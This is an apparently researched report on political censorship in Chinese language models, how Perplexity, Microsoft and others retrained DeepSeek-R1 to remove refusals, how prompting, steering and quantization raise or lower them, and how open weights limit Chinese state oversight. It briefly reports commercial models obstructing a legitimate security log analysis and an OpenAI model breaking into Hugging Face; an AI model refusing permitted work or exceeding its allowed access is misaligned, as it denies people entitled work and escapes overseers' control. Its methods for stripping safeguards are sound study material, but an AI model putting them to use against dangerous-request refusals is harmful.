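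Censorship also depends on how the prompt presents a subject. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 direct questions, it skipped its reasoning on the ones it censored. When Qiu and colleagues asked it to comment on a topic, it produced reasoning in all but 12 cases, which were errors or blank responses. In the tests of image-reading models, 36.5% of answers used official framing when the prompt named a subject in text, compared with 9.8% when the model saw a picture of the same subject.

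The way researchers access a model can raise or lower the refusal rate they measure. A hosted service may add a filter that the weights lack, as with QwQ, and a foreign host may leave out the developer's filter. Researchers who use only an API can't always tell which part of the system produced a refusal.

The language of a prompt affects how much a model censors and how it does so. Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts and found that R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. They had selected prompts that were censored in English, so no other language could have scored higher than English. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Chinese models deflected political requests, for example by sending the user to official channels, 23% of the time in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting only open refusals would miss most of that difference.

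### Western models

Western models also decline political questions, so a fair comparison has to separate political censorship from ordinary safety rules. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an older public set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party. Many of those prompts asked for something harmful that happened to involve China. A study using them would have made R1's refusals look unusual even though an American model shared them.

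Refusals made up 3.3% of the answers that Noels and colleagues collected. Russian models refused unusually often, especially in Russian. Among Western models, Google's Gemini with its default safety filters on refused most often, mostly when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about Chinese figures. Companies in several countries are thus most cautious about politics close to home. Some of these refusals were harmless, since saying that it did not know a person could also count as a refusal by a model.

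Several Western models are more guarded about China or closer to Beijing's line on it, particularly in Chinese. The American models tested by Liu and colleagues refused 22.9% of requests set in China and none set in a foreign democracy. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (OECD, 2026), a machine-written database entry, describes American models that often refuse to criticise Xi Jinping but readily criticise leaders of democracies.

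*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found some of the same pattern on Taiwan's sovereignty. It tested 17 hosted models with ten questions, asked in English and in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. Passing required a perfect score in both languages, so the number of failures is easy to misread. All six Chinese models failed, but so did 9 of the 11 Western models. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both languages, while GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 each scored 10 in English and 8 in Chinese. The French model Mistral Large 3 did worse than China's MiniMax M2.

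Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament. An answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass, so the test measures agreement with a contested position as well as openness. Because some models scored lower in English, Ko also suggests that Chinese developers may have tuned their models to spread propaganda abroad. Only DeepSeek Chat had a statistically significant gap between the languages, and that gap is based on four questions.

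### Regulation or training data

Chinese models might censor their answers because the law pushes developers to build in censorship, or because the models learned from censored text. Pan and Xu tested the second explanation by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. If Chinese text were the whole cause, each model should refuse far more often in Chinese. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. The test isn't decisive, because a model may carry what it learned from Chinese text into its English answers.

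Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as China's charity law and George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was smaller on these. If weaker technology or general caution explained the refusals, the gap should have been about as large on these questions too. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. Official framing was 12 percentage points more common in Chinese models than in others on highly sensitive subjects, and 3 points more common on the rest.

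The timing of model releases offers weaker support. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, came out before the 2023 Measures took effect. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the difference.

The behaviour of Western models is the best evidence that training data matters as well. Their developers have no duty to uphold the Core Socialist Values, yet prompts in Chinese made official framing more likely in all nine image-reading models, by a similar factor whatever their origin. The average difference between Chinese and American models is also less certain than single examples suggest. When Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, the Chinese models' extra caution on political requests was not statistically significant. It also disappeared when they left out the two most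 permissive American models.

None of these studies proves that regulation caused the censorship. Pan and Xu say so about their own work, as do Liu and colleagues. The censorship most likely has two causes. Training on censored and official Chinese text biases models from every country, most strongly in Chinese. The filters, and R1's tendency to recite official positions without reasoning, look like deliberate work by companies that face political content rules.

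The difference between R1 and QwQ shows that the rules still leave companies some choice about where to put the censorship. QwQ's total of only 13 refusals seems odd under standards that test a model's answers before any filter screens them. Alibaba may have filed a different version from the one it published. QwQ may also have answered many of the questions in officially acceptable terms, which a count of clear refusals would not include.

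## How uncensored versions of DeepSeek-R1 were made

In February 2025, about a month after DeepSeek published R1, the American search company Perplexity released a version retrained to remove its political censorship. Perplexity called the model R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. The company wanted to use R1 in its own products, but its team wrote that it could not use the model's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship", according to eWeek.

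### What Perplexity did

Perplexity trained R1 further on new questions and answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the steps:

1. Human experts identified about 300 topics that are censored in China.
2. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text about those topics in several languages.
3. With the classifier it found 40,000 prompts that were very likely to be sensitive, and it discarded any that contained personal information.
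4. For each prompt, the team produced a factual answer preceded by step-by-step reasoning in R1's usual style.
5. It trained R1 on these pairs of prompts and answers.

The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* adds that the prompts came from users and that Perplexity found the fourth step one of the hardest. The company did not disclose the source of the answers and reasoning. The reasoning was probably as important as the answers, because R1 skips it on the direct questions it censors. The new examples trained the model to reason through questions about censored topics, such as Tibet, as it does with other subjects.

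One of Perplexity's example questions was how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the American chip company Nvidia. The original R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no financial prediction. R1 1776 gave a detailed financial analysis, including the risk that China might retaliate against American companies "through export bans, tariffs, or cyberattacks".

Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test of more than 1,000 sensitive examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges looked for evasive or overly sanitised answers. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, they rated all of R1 1776's answers uncensored, while the original R1 censored its answers to about 85% of the questions. DeepSeek's V3 censored about 73%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5%, OpenAI's o3-mini 1% and GPT-4o none.

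Perplexity also checked that the model could still reason. R1 1776 and the original R1 scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other on three of four public benchmarks in language and mathematics. On the fourth, the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, R1 1776 scored 79.8% and R1 scored 80.96%, a difference of less than one of the competition's 30 problems.

Perplexity chose both the training topics and the test questions, so a perfect score on its test is weak evidence of how the model handles subjects that Perplexity's experts did not list.

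### Why retraining worked

The usual explanation is that R1 had learned the facts during pretraining, and that DeepSeek's post-training mainly changed what it would say. R1 1776 alone can't prove this, because the model could have learned about Tiananmen from the facts in Perplexity's 40,000 answers.

Better evidence comes from researchers who got censored models to answer without training them on anything about China. Naseh and colleagues left R1's weights unchanged and worded their prompts so that the model began reasoning before it answered. R1 then fully answered 97.86% of the 10,030 questions it had previously censored.

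*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such models know. The researchers assembled 90 questions on 12 sensitive subjects and more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention, such as the use of candles to commemorate Tiananmen. They put each question to a model ten times and counted a fact as revealed if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26% of the facts at first, and 73% after the researchers trained it on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to the sensitive subjects. The model must have known these facts already, because the training examples did not contain them.

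The censorship was also easy to weaken. Training on ordinary chat examples that were not about honesty made Qwen3's answers more truthful. Putting unrelated questions and truthful answers before a sensitive question had a similar effect, including on three much larger models, among them the May 2025 version of R1. The Qwen3 models could also detect false statements in their own answers. When the researchers asked a model to judge the accuracy of its own answers, presented as another model's work, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model.

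Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* describes a version of R1 retrained on about 350,000 multilingual examples covering topics with reported biases, plus 110,000 safety examples. R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for both sets. Microsoft does not explain how it got R1 to answer questions it normally blocks.

These experiments show that R1 and Qwen3 contain much information that they normally withhold. Perplexity's retraining may have worked by releasing such information, but this is still an inference, since nobody has separated what was already in R1 1776 from what the 40,000 answers added. The inference is strongest for famous subjects, because Casademunt and colleagues chose well-known topics and preferred questions that a model sometimes answered truthfully to those it always refused. Both choices favour facts already in the model. If censors removed a local protest from the Chinese internet,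 the training data may contain little about it to recover.

### Refusals that came back

Independent tests mostly confirm that R1 1776 no longer refuses. Naseh and colleagues asked it their 10,030 questions through Perplexity's API and found no refusals or stock answers. Microsoft tried 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 blocks, and R1 1776 answered 99.1%.

In March 2025, however, a pseudonymous tester, xlr8harder, compared how models respond to requests critical of the Chinese government in different languages. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that R1 1776 refused many of the requests written in Chinese. Vagrant Gautam, a computational linguist quoted in the article, said such differences were unsurprising because models' training data contains little criticism of the government in Chinese.

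Quantization, which companies often use to save memory and make a model cheaper to run by rounding its weights, can also cause the model to refuse political topics. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 built on Meta's Llama. The paper used a program that gets a model to name topics it avoids, checks whether it refuses requests about them, and uses each confirmed topic to search for more. R1 1776 refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including human rights and the status of Taiwan and Tibet, when its weights were stored in 8 bits each, but none of them at the original 16 bits.

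This had already affected Perplexity's customers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company's API had been running a quantized version, which censored much more than the version it had evaluated during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025, about seven weeks after the release. If xlr8harder used that API in March, quantization may explain some of the refusals in Chinese.

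A forum post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, offers a plausible explanation. If a weight in the original model is 0.500 and Perplexity's training raises it to 0.503, rounding to two decimal places returns it to 0.50, erasing the change. If the retraining consisted largely of small shifts like this across many weights, rounding would undo much of it and the old refusals would reappear. Nobody in the discussion had measured the shifts, so this remains a guess.

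Rager and colleagues also found many political refusals in DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter version of R1, where Naseh and colleagues had found almost none. The difference may come from the prompts. Naseh and colleagues asked direct questions, while Rager and colleagues searched for refusals and had the model write its own requests for help with each topic.

### Errors and lost ability

R1 1776 answers more questions than R1, but its answers are not necessarily more accurate. Naseh and colleagues took 600 of their questions and compared R1 1776's answers with those they had obtained from the original R1 by prompting. They asked two OpenAI models which answer was more factually accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58% of cases, and o3 in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter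 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. Qin had signed the manifesto but not written it.

The judges only chose the better answer of each pair, so these percentages don't measure how often answers were wrong. They are still evidence against the idea that the retraining only exposed information R1 already contained. Perplexity's examples may also have trained the model to answer confidently on subjects it had little information about.

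Microsoft compared the original R1, R1 1776 and its own version on a wider range of tests than the four public benchmarks in DeepLearning.AI's summary:

| Test | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on blocked topics answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Relevance of those answers (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| School mathematics in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
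| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 53.1% | 48.4% | 63.2% |

Perplexity claimed that the retraining had no effect on reasoning. This is true for general knowledge and for mathematics in English, but not for school mathematics in Chinese, where R1 1776 lost more than 8 percentage points, and probably not for programming. Microsoft had an interest in making its own model look better, but that would not explain why R1 1776 did worse than the original. Censorship can be removed without this loss, since Microsoft's version improved on both the Chinese mathematics and the programming tests.

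A model can stop refusing and still answer badly. Both retrained models answered about 99% of the prompts, but R1 1776's answers scored almost a full point lower on relevance.

Nearly all of these tests are better at finding hard censorship than soft censorship. Perplexity's judges looked for sanitised answers, which would catch some soft censorship. But AI judges often miss a fluent answer that takes the official view, as they did in the tests of image-reading models. Casademunt and colleagues used a stricter method, checking answers against individual facts, and found that none of their techniques eliminated false statements. R1 1776 may therefore keep some of R1's official framing even where it no longer refuses to answer.

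### Whether one slant replaced another

Some critics objected that Perplexity had replaced Chinese political bias with American bias. A blog post from the week of the release, *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025), calls R1 1776 a "high-tech Trojan horse" that substitutes one form of censorship for another. "Censorship" is an exaggeration for a model that answers more questions than before. The concern about bias is more serious, because Perplexity chose topics that are sensitive in China, did not say who or what wrote the 40,000 answers, and gave the model a patriotic American name.

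Training on political text can change a model's opinions. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 64,000 examples of text scripted by the Chinese state. The original model had called China an autocracy, but the retrained one called it democratic and used the Communist Party's term "people's democracy". Perplexity trained R1 differently, but 40,000 answers with a consistent American slant could plausibly have moved R1 in the other direction.

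Naseh and colleagues came closest to testing whether R1 1776 had simply taken on American views. They used OpenAI's o3-mini-high as a relatively unbiased reference and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the original R1, prompted into answering, or R1 1776 gave answers closer to it. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1 about 70% of the time. R1 1776 had therefore moved away from an American model's answers, which a simple transfer of American views would not produce. But the test does not show in which direction R1 1776 moved, and errors like the one about Qin would also have increased the distance.

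Developers can avoid much of the problem by not adding political answers. Casademunt and colleagues recovered suppressed facts with training data unrelated to China, and found that data written by the censored models themselves generally worked better than data from Western models. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reduced political refusals in another Qwen3 model by adjusting its internal signals, without adding new information or a political position. Someone still has to decide what counts as a truthful answer. Casademunt and colleagues took their list of facts from GPT-4.1-mini and checked it with Google's Gemini. Relying on other models in this way is reasonable for facts such as the date of a massacre, but more debatable for questions such as the status of Taiwan.

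### Newer models and the cost of removal

Companies have continued to release uncensored versions as Chinese models have improved. In November 2025 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing announced a smaller, uncensored R1. According to its *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025), the company removed more than 300 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, along with weights tied to political restrictions, and then retrained the rest to restore accuracy. The smaller model needs about half the memory, which also reduces costs.

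In July 2026 Multiverse Computing made uncensored versions of two newer models and did not state any reduction in their size. *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) reports mixed effects on ability. The GLM model's score rose from 25.60 to 30.16 on a programming benchmark but fell from 42 to 38 on a benchmark of work in a computer terminal. The Qwen model lost about 3.5 points on a test of following instructions. Multiverse measured the drop in censorship with an internal benchmark, so its claims are weaker evidence than the outside tests of R1 1776.

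Perplexity, Microsoft and Multiverse all tried to remove DeepSeek-R1's political restrictions. Microsoft says it also strengthened other safeguards, and Multiverse says it left them intact. Cruder methods weaken all refusals, including refusals of dangerous requests.

Removing the censorship takes far less data than making the model did. Perplexity used about 40,000 prompts and Microsoft about 460,000 examples, whereas pretraining takes billions or trillions. Neither company's model card gives a cost, so the financial saving is hard to estimate. Removing censorship from a model as large as R1 still takes a company's resources. Multiverse says the hardware needed just to run the full model costs well into the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Naseh and colleagues consider retraining it beyond the means of academic researchers.

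Smaller models are much cheaper to change. Casademunt and colleagues chose Qwen3 models that fit on a single graphics processor, so a university group or a hobbyist could repeat their work. Prompting costs even less because it needs no training. Naseh and colleagues question whether retraining R1 is worth the expense when a few extra words in the prompt produce similar results. It probably isn't for a single researcher, but a company that serves the public can't expect every customer to know which words to add.

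## Which forms of oversight end when weights are published

Perplexity needed no permission from DeepSeek or Chinese officials to retrain R1, and neither could have undone the result. State oversight of an AI service consists of separate powers to inspect the service before launch, identify its users, read its logs, order a correction, suspend it, recall the product and punish the provider. Publishing the weights ends some of these powers but not others, and several then depend on whoever runs a copy instead of on the developer.

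| Power | DeepSeek's own chatbot in China | A copy running in China | A copy running abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect before launch | Yes, through filing | Only if it serves the public | No |
| Identify users | Yes, through DeepSeek | Through the operator, if there is one | No |
| Read logs | Yes, through DeepSeek | Through the operator, if it keeps any | No |
| Order a correction | Yes | Yes, if it serves the public | No |
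| Suspend the service | Yes | Yes, if it serves the public | No, but officials can block access from China |
| Recall the product | Yes, because DeepSeek can replace the model | No | No |
| Punish the provider | Yes | Yes, if it serves the public | No, though the original developer is still in China |

### What happens to each power

Officials usually see the original model, because the large developers have to file their own chatbots, but the published weights may differ from the filed version, as may have happened with QwQ. The foreign maker of a derivative doesn't have to show Chinese officials anything before release. Once the derivative is published, officials can download it and test it as thoroughly as they like, which they could not do with a closed foreign model. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, argues more broadly in *模型开源，力破西方偏见* (2026) that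 researchers, businesses and independent developers can all examine an open model and repair its flaws without waiting for the provider.

Identifying users and reading logs both require an intermediary between the user and the model. A download site may record which account fetched a file, but the user can then pass the file on using a memory stick. Yuyuan Tantian describes a case from July 2026, after an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. The security team had more than ten thousand log entries to analyse, and the commercial models it tried repeatedly obstructed the work. It then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished within hours. Zhipu could not refuse or record the request, and the same would be true for a user with worse intentions.

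If foreigners could use DeepSeek's models only through its own API, the company could log their requests and cut them off, and the Chinese authorities could order it to do so. When the authorities let companies publish weights, they give up this way of monitoring and blocking anyone who uses a copy.

Publishing the weights makes corrections slower. If the CAC told DeepSeek to retrain R1, the change would reach DeepSeek's own chatbot and applications that use DeepSeek's API, but not Chinese companies running their own downloaded copies. The regulator would have to find each of those companies and order it to replace the model.

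Once weights are published, no government can recall every copy. Chinese officials can still have a Chinese website delete a file, or seize a particular computer. They also keep almost all of their power to punish Chinese developers, whose staff, offices and bank accounts are still in China. But they lack a clear offence to punish, because the content rules do not plainly cover publishing weights.

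### One uncensored model in four places

The same file can be subject to nearly all of these powers or almost none. R1 1776, Perplexity's uncensored version of DeepSeek R1, is a useful example because its answers would break the content rules wherever they apply.

A company that runs the model on an American cloud for American customers is subject to American law. Nobody is responsible under China's content rules, and the MIT licence gives DeepSeek no grounds to object to the model's political answers. Chinese officials could learn of the service from its website, but they could not see who uses it or what users ask, except perhaps for connections that start in China. If the service reached the Chinese public, the CAC could have it blocked in China, but it would keep running elsewhere.

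A company that runs a public app in China is responsible for every answer the app gives. To offer R1 1776, it would probably need a full filing, and the model would almost certainly fail. According to a guide from the Guangzhou city government, such a filing goes from the provincial internet office up to the CAC. A company might skip this and display DeepSeek's filing number while running R1 1776. An app store that checked only the number would miss the substitution, but an inspector, a competitor or a user could expose it with one question about Tiananmen. Officials could then order the app offline and punish the company. The state keeps the most power in this setting, though it can't do anything about the original file.

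A Chinese company could let staff use R1 1776 to write code or summarise reports without falling under the 2023 Measures, which exclude internal use. The company would still be subject to general laws on data and network security. Its technicians could read the logs, but regulators would probably learn of the model only through an inspection or a complaint. Regulators could intervene much more easily if the company let customers talk to the model, because it would then be a public service. Banks have further rules to consider. The newsletter China Policy reports that the central bank issued three standards in 2024 on open-source software in finance, including one on managing it.

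On a private computer in China, the owner is a user, not a provider, so the Measures do not require them to file the model or censor its answers. The full R1 1776 is too large for almost any home computer, but smaller uncensored models are not. If the machine is offline, only the owner and anyone who can see the screen will know what the model says. Obtaining the file is the step most likely to leave a trace. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), writing in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, note that people in China cannot reach Hugging Face directly, so the owner would need a way around the block, a Chinese host or a friend with a copy. Police could confiscate the computer, but they would first need another reason to examine it. If the owner posted the model's answers online, both the owner and the platform could be penalized under older rules about what people publish.

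### Campaigns and penalties in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have enforced the rules mostly in the public setting. Much of the enforcement happens in campaigns called Qinglang ("clear and bright"), in which the CAC sets targets and local offices search for violations. On 30 April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Its plan, quoted by the American law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner, was to clean up illegal AI applications first, then turn to rumours, pornography and other harmful output. In Shanghai, unregistered AI services were one of six targets. By mid-June the city's regulator had taken down about 2,700 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) and penalised more than 1,400 accounts, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025).

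A four-month campaign followed in April 2026. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, a translation of the notice, lists failure to file a model first among the opening phase's seven targets. By early July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, as well as more than 26,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), a later entry in a database of AI incidents, gives figures of 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. These probably cover the second phase, though the entry is machine-written and does not specify the period.

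The totals show that regulators can act against large numbers of public services. They are a poor guide to how many unfiled models regulators found, because they combine missing filings with fake news, missing labels and many other violations. They also do not measure how many violators went unnoticed. The Chinese word for the action taken, *chuzhi*, can mean anything from a warning to closure.

Two cases from September 2026 give a better idea of what happens to a small operator. They are among ten that the CAC released and Xinhua carried as *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026).

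- A company in Sichuan ran a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, that offered AI chat and image generation. It had not carried out a security assessment, and it had not labelled the output as AI-generated, either visibly or in the files' metadata. The regulator ordered the mini-program offline.
- A company in Jiangsu ran two websites as an "API relay station", passing customers' questions on to several companies' models. It had not carried out a security assessment either. The regulator issued a warning, ordered it to correct the problem and called for strict treatment of the people responsible.

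The second case matters for uncensored derivatives because a relay would let people in China use a model hosted abroad without owning expensive hardware or getting around the block themselves. The CAC did not identify the models involved, so they may all have been ordinary Chinese ones. The penalties were mild. Neither AI case led to a fine, unlike six of the other eight cases on the list, which mostly concerned hacking, data leaks and personal information.

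Penalties can be much heavier when other crimes are involved. In January 2026 the law firm Merits & Tree reported an appeal hearing in China's first case of an AI service provider sentenced over obscene content. All of these measures applied to people offering something to the public, and none of the notices describes a penalty for a developer that published weights.

### Model libraries and clouds

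Chinese websites that host models are under more pressure than the developers who upload to them. The seventh target of the 2026 campaign was weak management of open-source models. The notice criticised open-source communities that do not verify identities, lack procedures for reviewing uploads and responding to emergencies, or are slow to deal with high-risk datasets and models. China Policy says hosts can be penalised for these failings. The CAC can therefore press a Chinese host to remove an uncensored derivative, even if the derivative's maker is beyond its reach.

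It is unclear how far this goes. The notice does not define a high-risk model, so the term could cover a model that discusses Tibet, one built to write malware, or both. It also does not specify whether a library must identify people who only download. The authorities removed nine open-source datasets in the first phase, but Xinhua does not mention any removed models. The state's English announcement, Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), covers checks on model registration and training data but omits open-source communities, perhaps only because it is short.

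More detailed rules may be coming. China Policy describes a draft national standard for platforms that host open models, with Alibaba's cloud subsidiary among its drafters. Alibaba runs ModelScope, the main Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face, so it would be helping to write the rules for its own library. When China Policy compared the two libraries, ModelScope held about 170,000 models and Hugging Face more than 2 million. Strict rules for Chinese libraries would therefore not apply to most of the world's open models, and might lead Chinese developers to rely on foreign sites even more.

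App stores are another checkpoint. During the campaign, Huawei added a review of AI filings and content labels to its store. The review does not affect weights run on a laptop, but it makes them harder to turn into a popular phone app.

The duties of cloud companies are less clear. Some might count as "technical supporters" under the deep synthesis rules and so have to make a filing. A Chinese cloud company that offers the public a ready-made derivative through an API is itself a provider. One that only rents out processors, on which customers install whatever they like, fits the rules less well. It would know who is paying and how much computing they use, but normally not what the model generates. Regulators could order it to cut off a customer once they had found a problem, but finding the problem would be difficult.

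### What Chinese experts say about the loss

Chinese experts have discussed these limits openly. In May 2026 the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, held a roundtable that touched on open models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised concerns there that developers cannot recall published weights, and that neither developers nor regulators can trace the files once others have modified and redistributed them. The paper paraphrases these remarks, so Gu may have put them more cautiously. Gu was speaking as an academic, not for the court.

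At the same roundtable, Gu described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty" and did not conclude that China should keep its models closed. The legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei develop a related idea in *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (2026). As Cheung and Wang summarise it, a Chinese institution that depends on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system and may lose access at any time. A Chinese closed model would solve the first two problems but not the third. These scholars think publication improves oversight in one respect, because it gives a bank or ministry control over the model it uses that it would not have over a company's service.

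Zhang and Xu also see an advantage in how hard it would be for American regulators to stop Chinese weights from spreading once they are on Hugging Face. Chinese regulators would have the same difficulty if they decided a year later that a model was too dangerous. Zhang and Xu call for legal rules, infrastructure and community governance to support open weights, but none of these would allow a released model to be recalled.

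Yuyuan Tantian comes closer to an official acknowledgement of the problem. In a July 2026 commentary, it asks who should be responsible, after a model's release, for disclosing vulnerabilities, reporting serious incidents and governing derivatives, and quotes an unnamed AI policy specialist who wants procedures for all three. The question suggests that no one has been given these responsibilities yet. Officials could learn from incident reports about harm they would otherwise miss, and a shared system for vulnerabilities could help operators fix their copies. But both depend on people reporting problems, and someone who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards has little reason to do so.

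Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, is less worried about this loss of oversight. According to a summary by China Policy, Fu argued in June 2025 that open development produces its own controls, because outside developers scrutinise models and find weaknesses faster. Fu wants regulators to divide responsibility among developers, deployers, platforms and users. That would suit Alibaba, which would not have to answer for everything people do with Qwen. It also matches how control works in practice, since officials can still reach most Chinese deployers and platforms. The weakness in Fu's argument is that community scrutiny does not restrain private users.

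### How much control the state had to lose

Beijing does lose oversight of copies abroad, but it is mainly giving up powers it might have wanted later, since its content rules were never meant to control what chatbots tell people in other countries.

Within China, open weights have not removed the state's control over mass political communication. Most of that control was in place before anyone could download a capable language model. Webster points out that people in China pass through several layers of identity checks and surveillance to get online and use the large platforms. An attempt to mobilise many people would therefore probably be traceable whether or not it involved AI. WeChat's censors have the same chance to delete a banned essay whether a person or R1 1776 wrote it.

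Webster's point about the cost of hardware is less convincing for political speech. A model that fits on a laptop can write a passable essay and restate its argument in a thousand ways, which might defeat a filter that searches for particular phrases. This is the most plausible way uncensored weights could weaken domestic control, though none of the enforcement notices describes such a case.

Whoever generated those thousand versions would still need accounts to post them. The second phase of the 2026 campaign targeted people who use AI to run accounts automatically, register them in bulk and mass-produce near-identical posts. The CAC can pursue these networks of accounts through the platforms without knowing which model wrote the text.

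The state does lose some power over private reading. Someone running an uncensored model on an offline computer can ask about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown without any platform recording the question, whereas the state would have had power over the same conversation with DeepSeek's chatbot. But people who could get around the blocks on foreign websites could already read about the crackdown.

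## Why Beijing has allowed open release

Most explanations of why Beijing tolerates open weights come from outside analysts, who infer officials' reasons from speeches, company behaviour and conversations with Chinese experts. Some think open release does the party little harm. Others think it brings China benefits that outweigh the lost control, or that officials expect any serious danger to appear in the United States first. These explanations can all be partly true, but they support different predictions about what Beijing will do as models get stronger.

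### Political control without control of the weights

Content security is meant to control what the public inside China sees, and the state can do that through identity checks and surveillance on Chinese platforms. Webster thinks officials are confident, and probably right, that they adequately control the domestic internet. He adds that discontent too widespread for the state to suppress would threaten the party with or without AI.

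The content rules and their enforcement fit this account because they target public services, not the publication of weights. There is less evidence of what officials believe. Webster bases his hypotheses on a year of conversations with Chinese and foreign experts, and quotes no official on the point.

More seriously, the account covers only political speech. Identity checks on WeChat make it harder to organise a protest, but they don't stop a foreign criminal from using a Chinese model to attack a Chinese hospital. The account also doesn't explain why Beijing would encourage open release, only why it has one less reason to forbid it.

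### Who can run the largest models

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang in July 2026 that publishing the weights of China's most advanced models changes little. The engineer said that most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the one actor with enough, the United States, already has stronger models.

Few people can run the largest models on their own computers. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights fill about 1,400 gigabytes of memory even when compressed to four bits each, while an expensive gaming graphics card has about 32. But users outside China can rent such models by the hour from hosting companies, so the hardware requirements do little to explain why Beijing tolerates their release. Hardware is also not a barrier to generating uncensored political writing, because models with 8 billion weights can already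 write political essays. Compressed the same way, a model of that size needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop.

Smaller models can be dangerous too. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, gives the size of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as 743 billion parameters, about a quarter of Kimi K3's. It nevertheless scored 84.5 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, the best result of any model. The models people can run at home are also improving, and Import AI (2025) describes work by Stanford University and the company Together AI to measure how fast.

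Webster makes a stronger version of the argument by considering a model's users as well as the model itself. His example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first restricted to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic also had skilled security experts and enormous computing power to use with it. An open Chinese release would create a new threat to China only if somebody had the skill, resources and motive to attack the country and lacked only a better model. Webster isn't sure that such people exist. The argument gets weaker as models do more of the experts' work themselves.

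### Adoption, influence and scarce chips

Open release also helps China compete with the United States despite having far fewer advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Cheung and Wang, who report the remark, also cite figures showing that the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion.

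A company with few chips has to divide them between training its next model and serving customers. If it publishes its weights, other companies can serve the model on chips they have already bought. Chan, a commentator quoted by Scientific American before Kimi K3's weights appeared, said this would "unlock all that extra compute capacity". The developer gives up some revenue but gains users and can keep more of its own chips for training. It may recover some of this revenue, since Moonshot and Alibaba have both sought a share of revenue from outside hosts.

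Cheung and Wang see a second benefit, for Chinese chipmakers. Most AI developers write for CUDA, the software that runs on chips from the American company Nvidia, so customers find it hard to switch to another supplier. When a popular model's weights are public, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can adapt their own software to run it well. Liang said domestic products were quickly eroding Nvidia's advantage, though it still took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's and production remained limited. DeepSeek could also let Huawei adapt its software by sharing the weights privately, but publication gives many outside developers and customers a reason to try the model on Chinese hardware.

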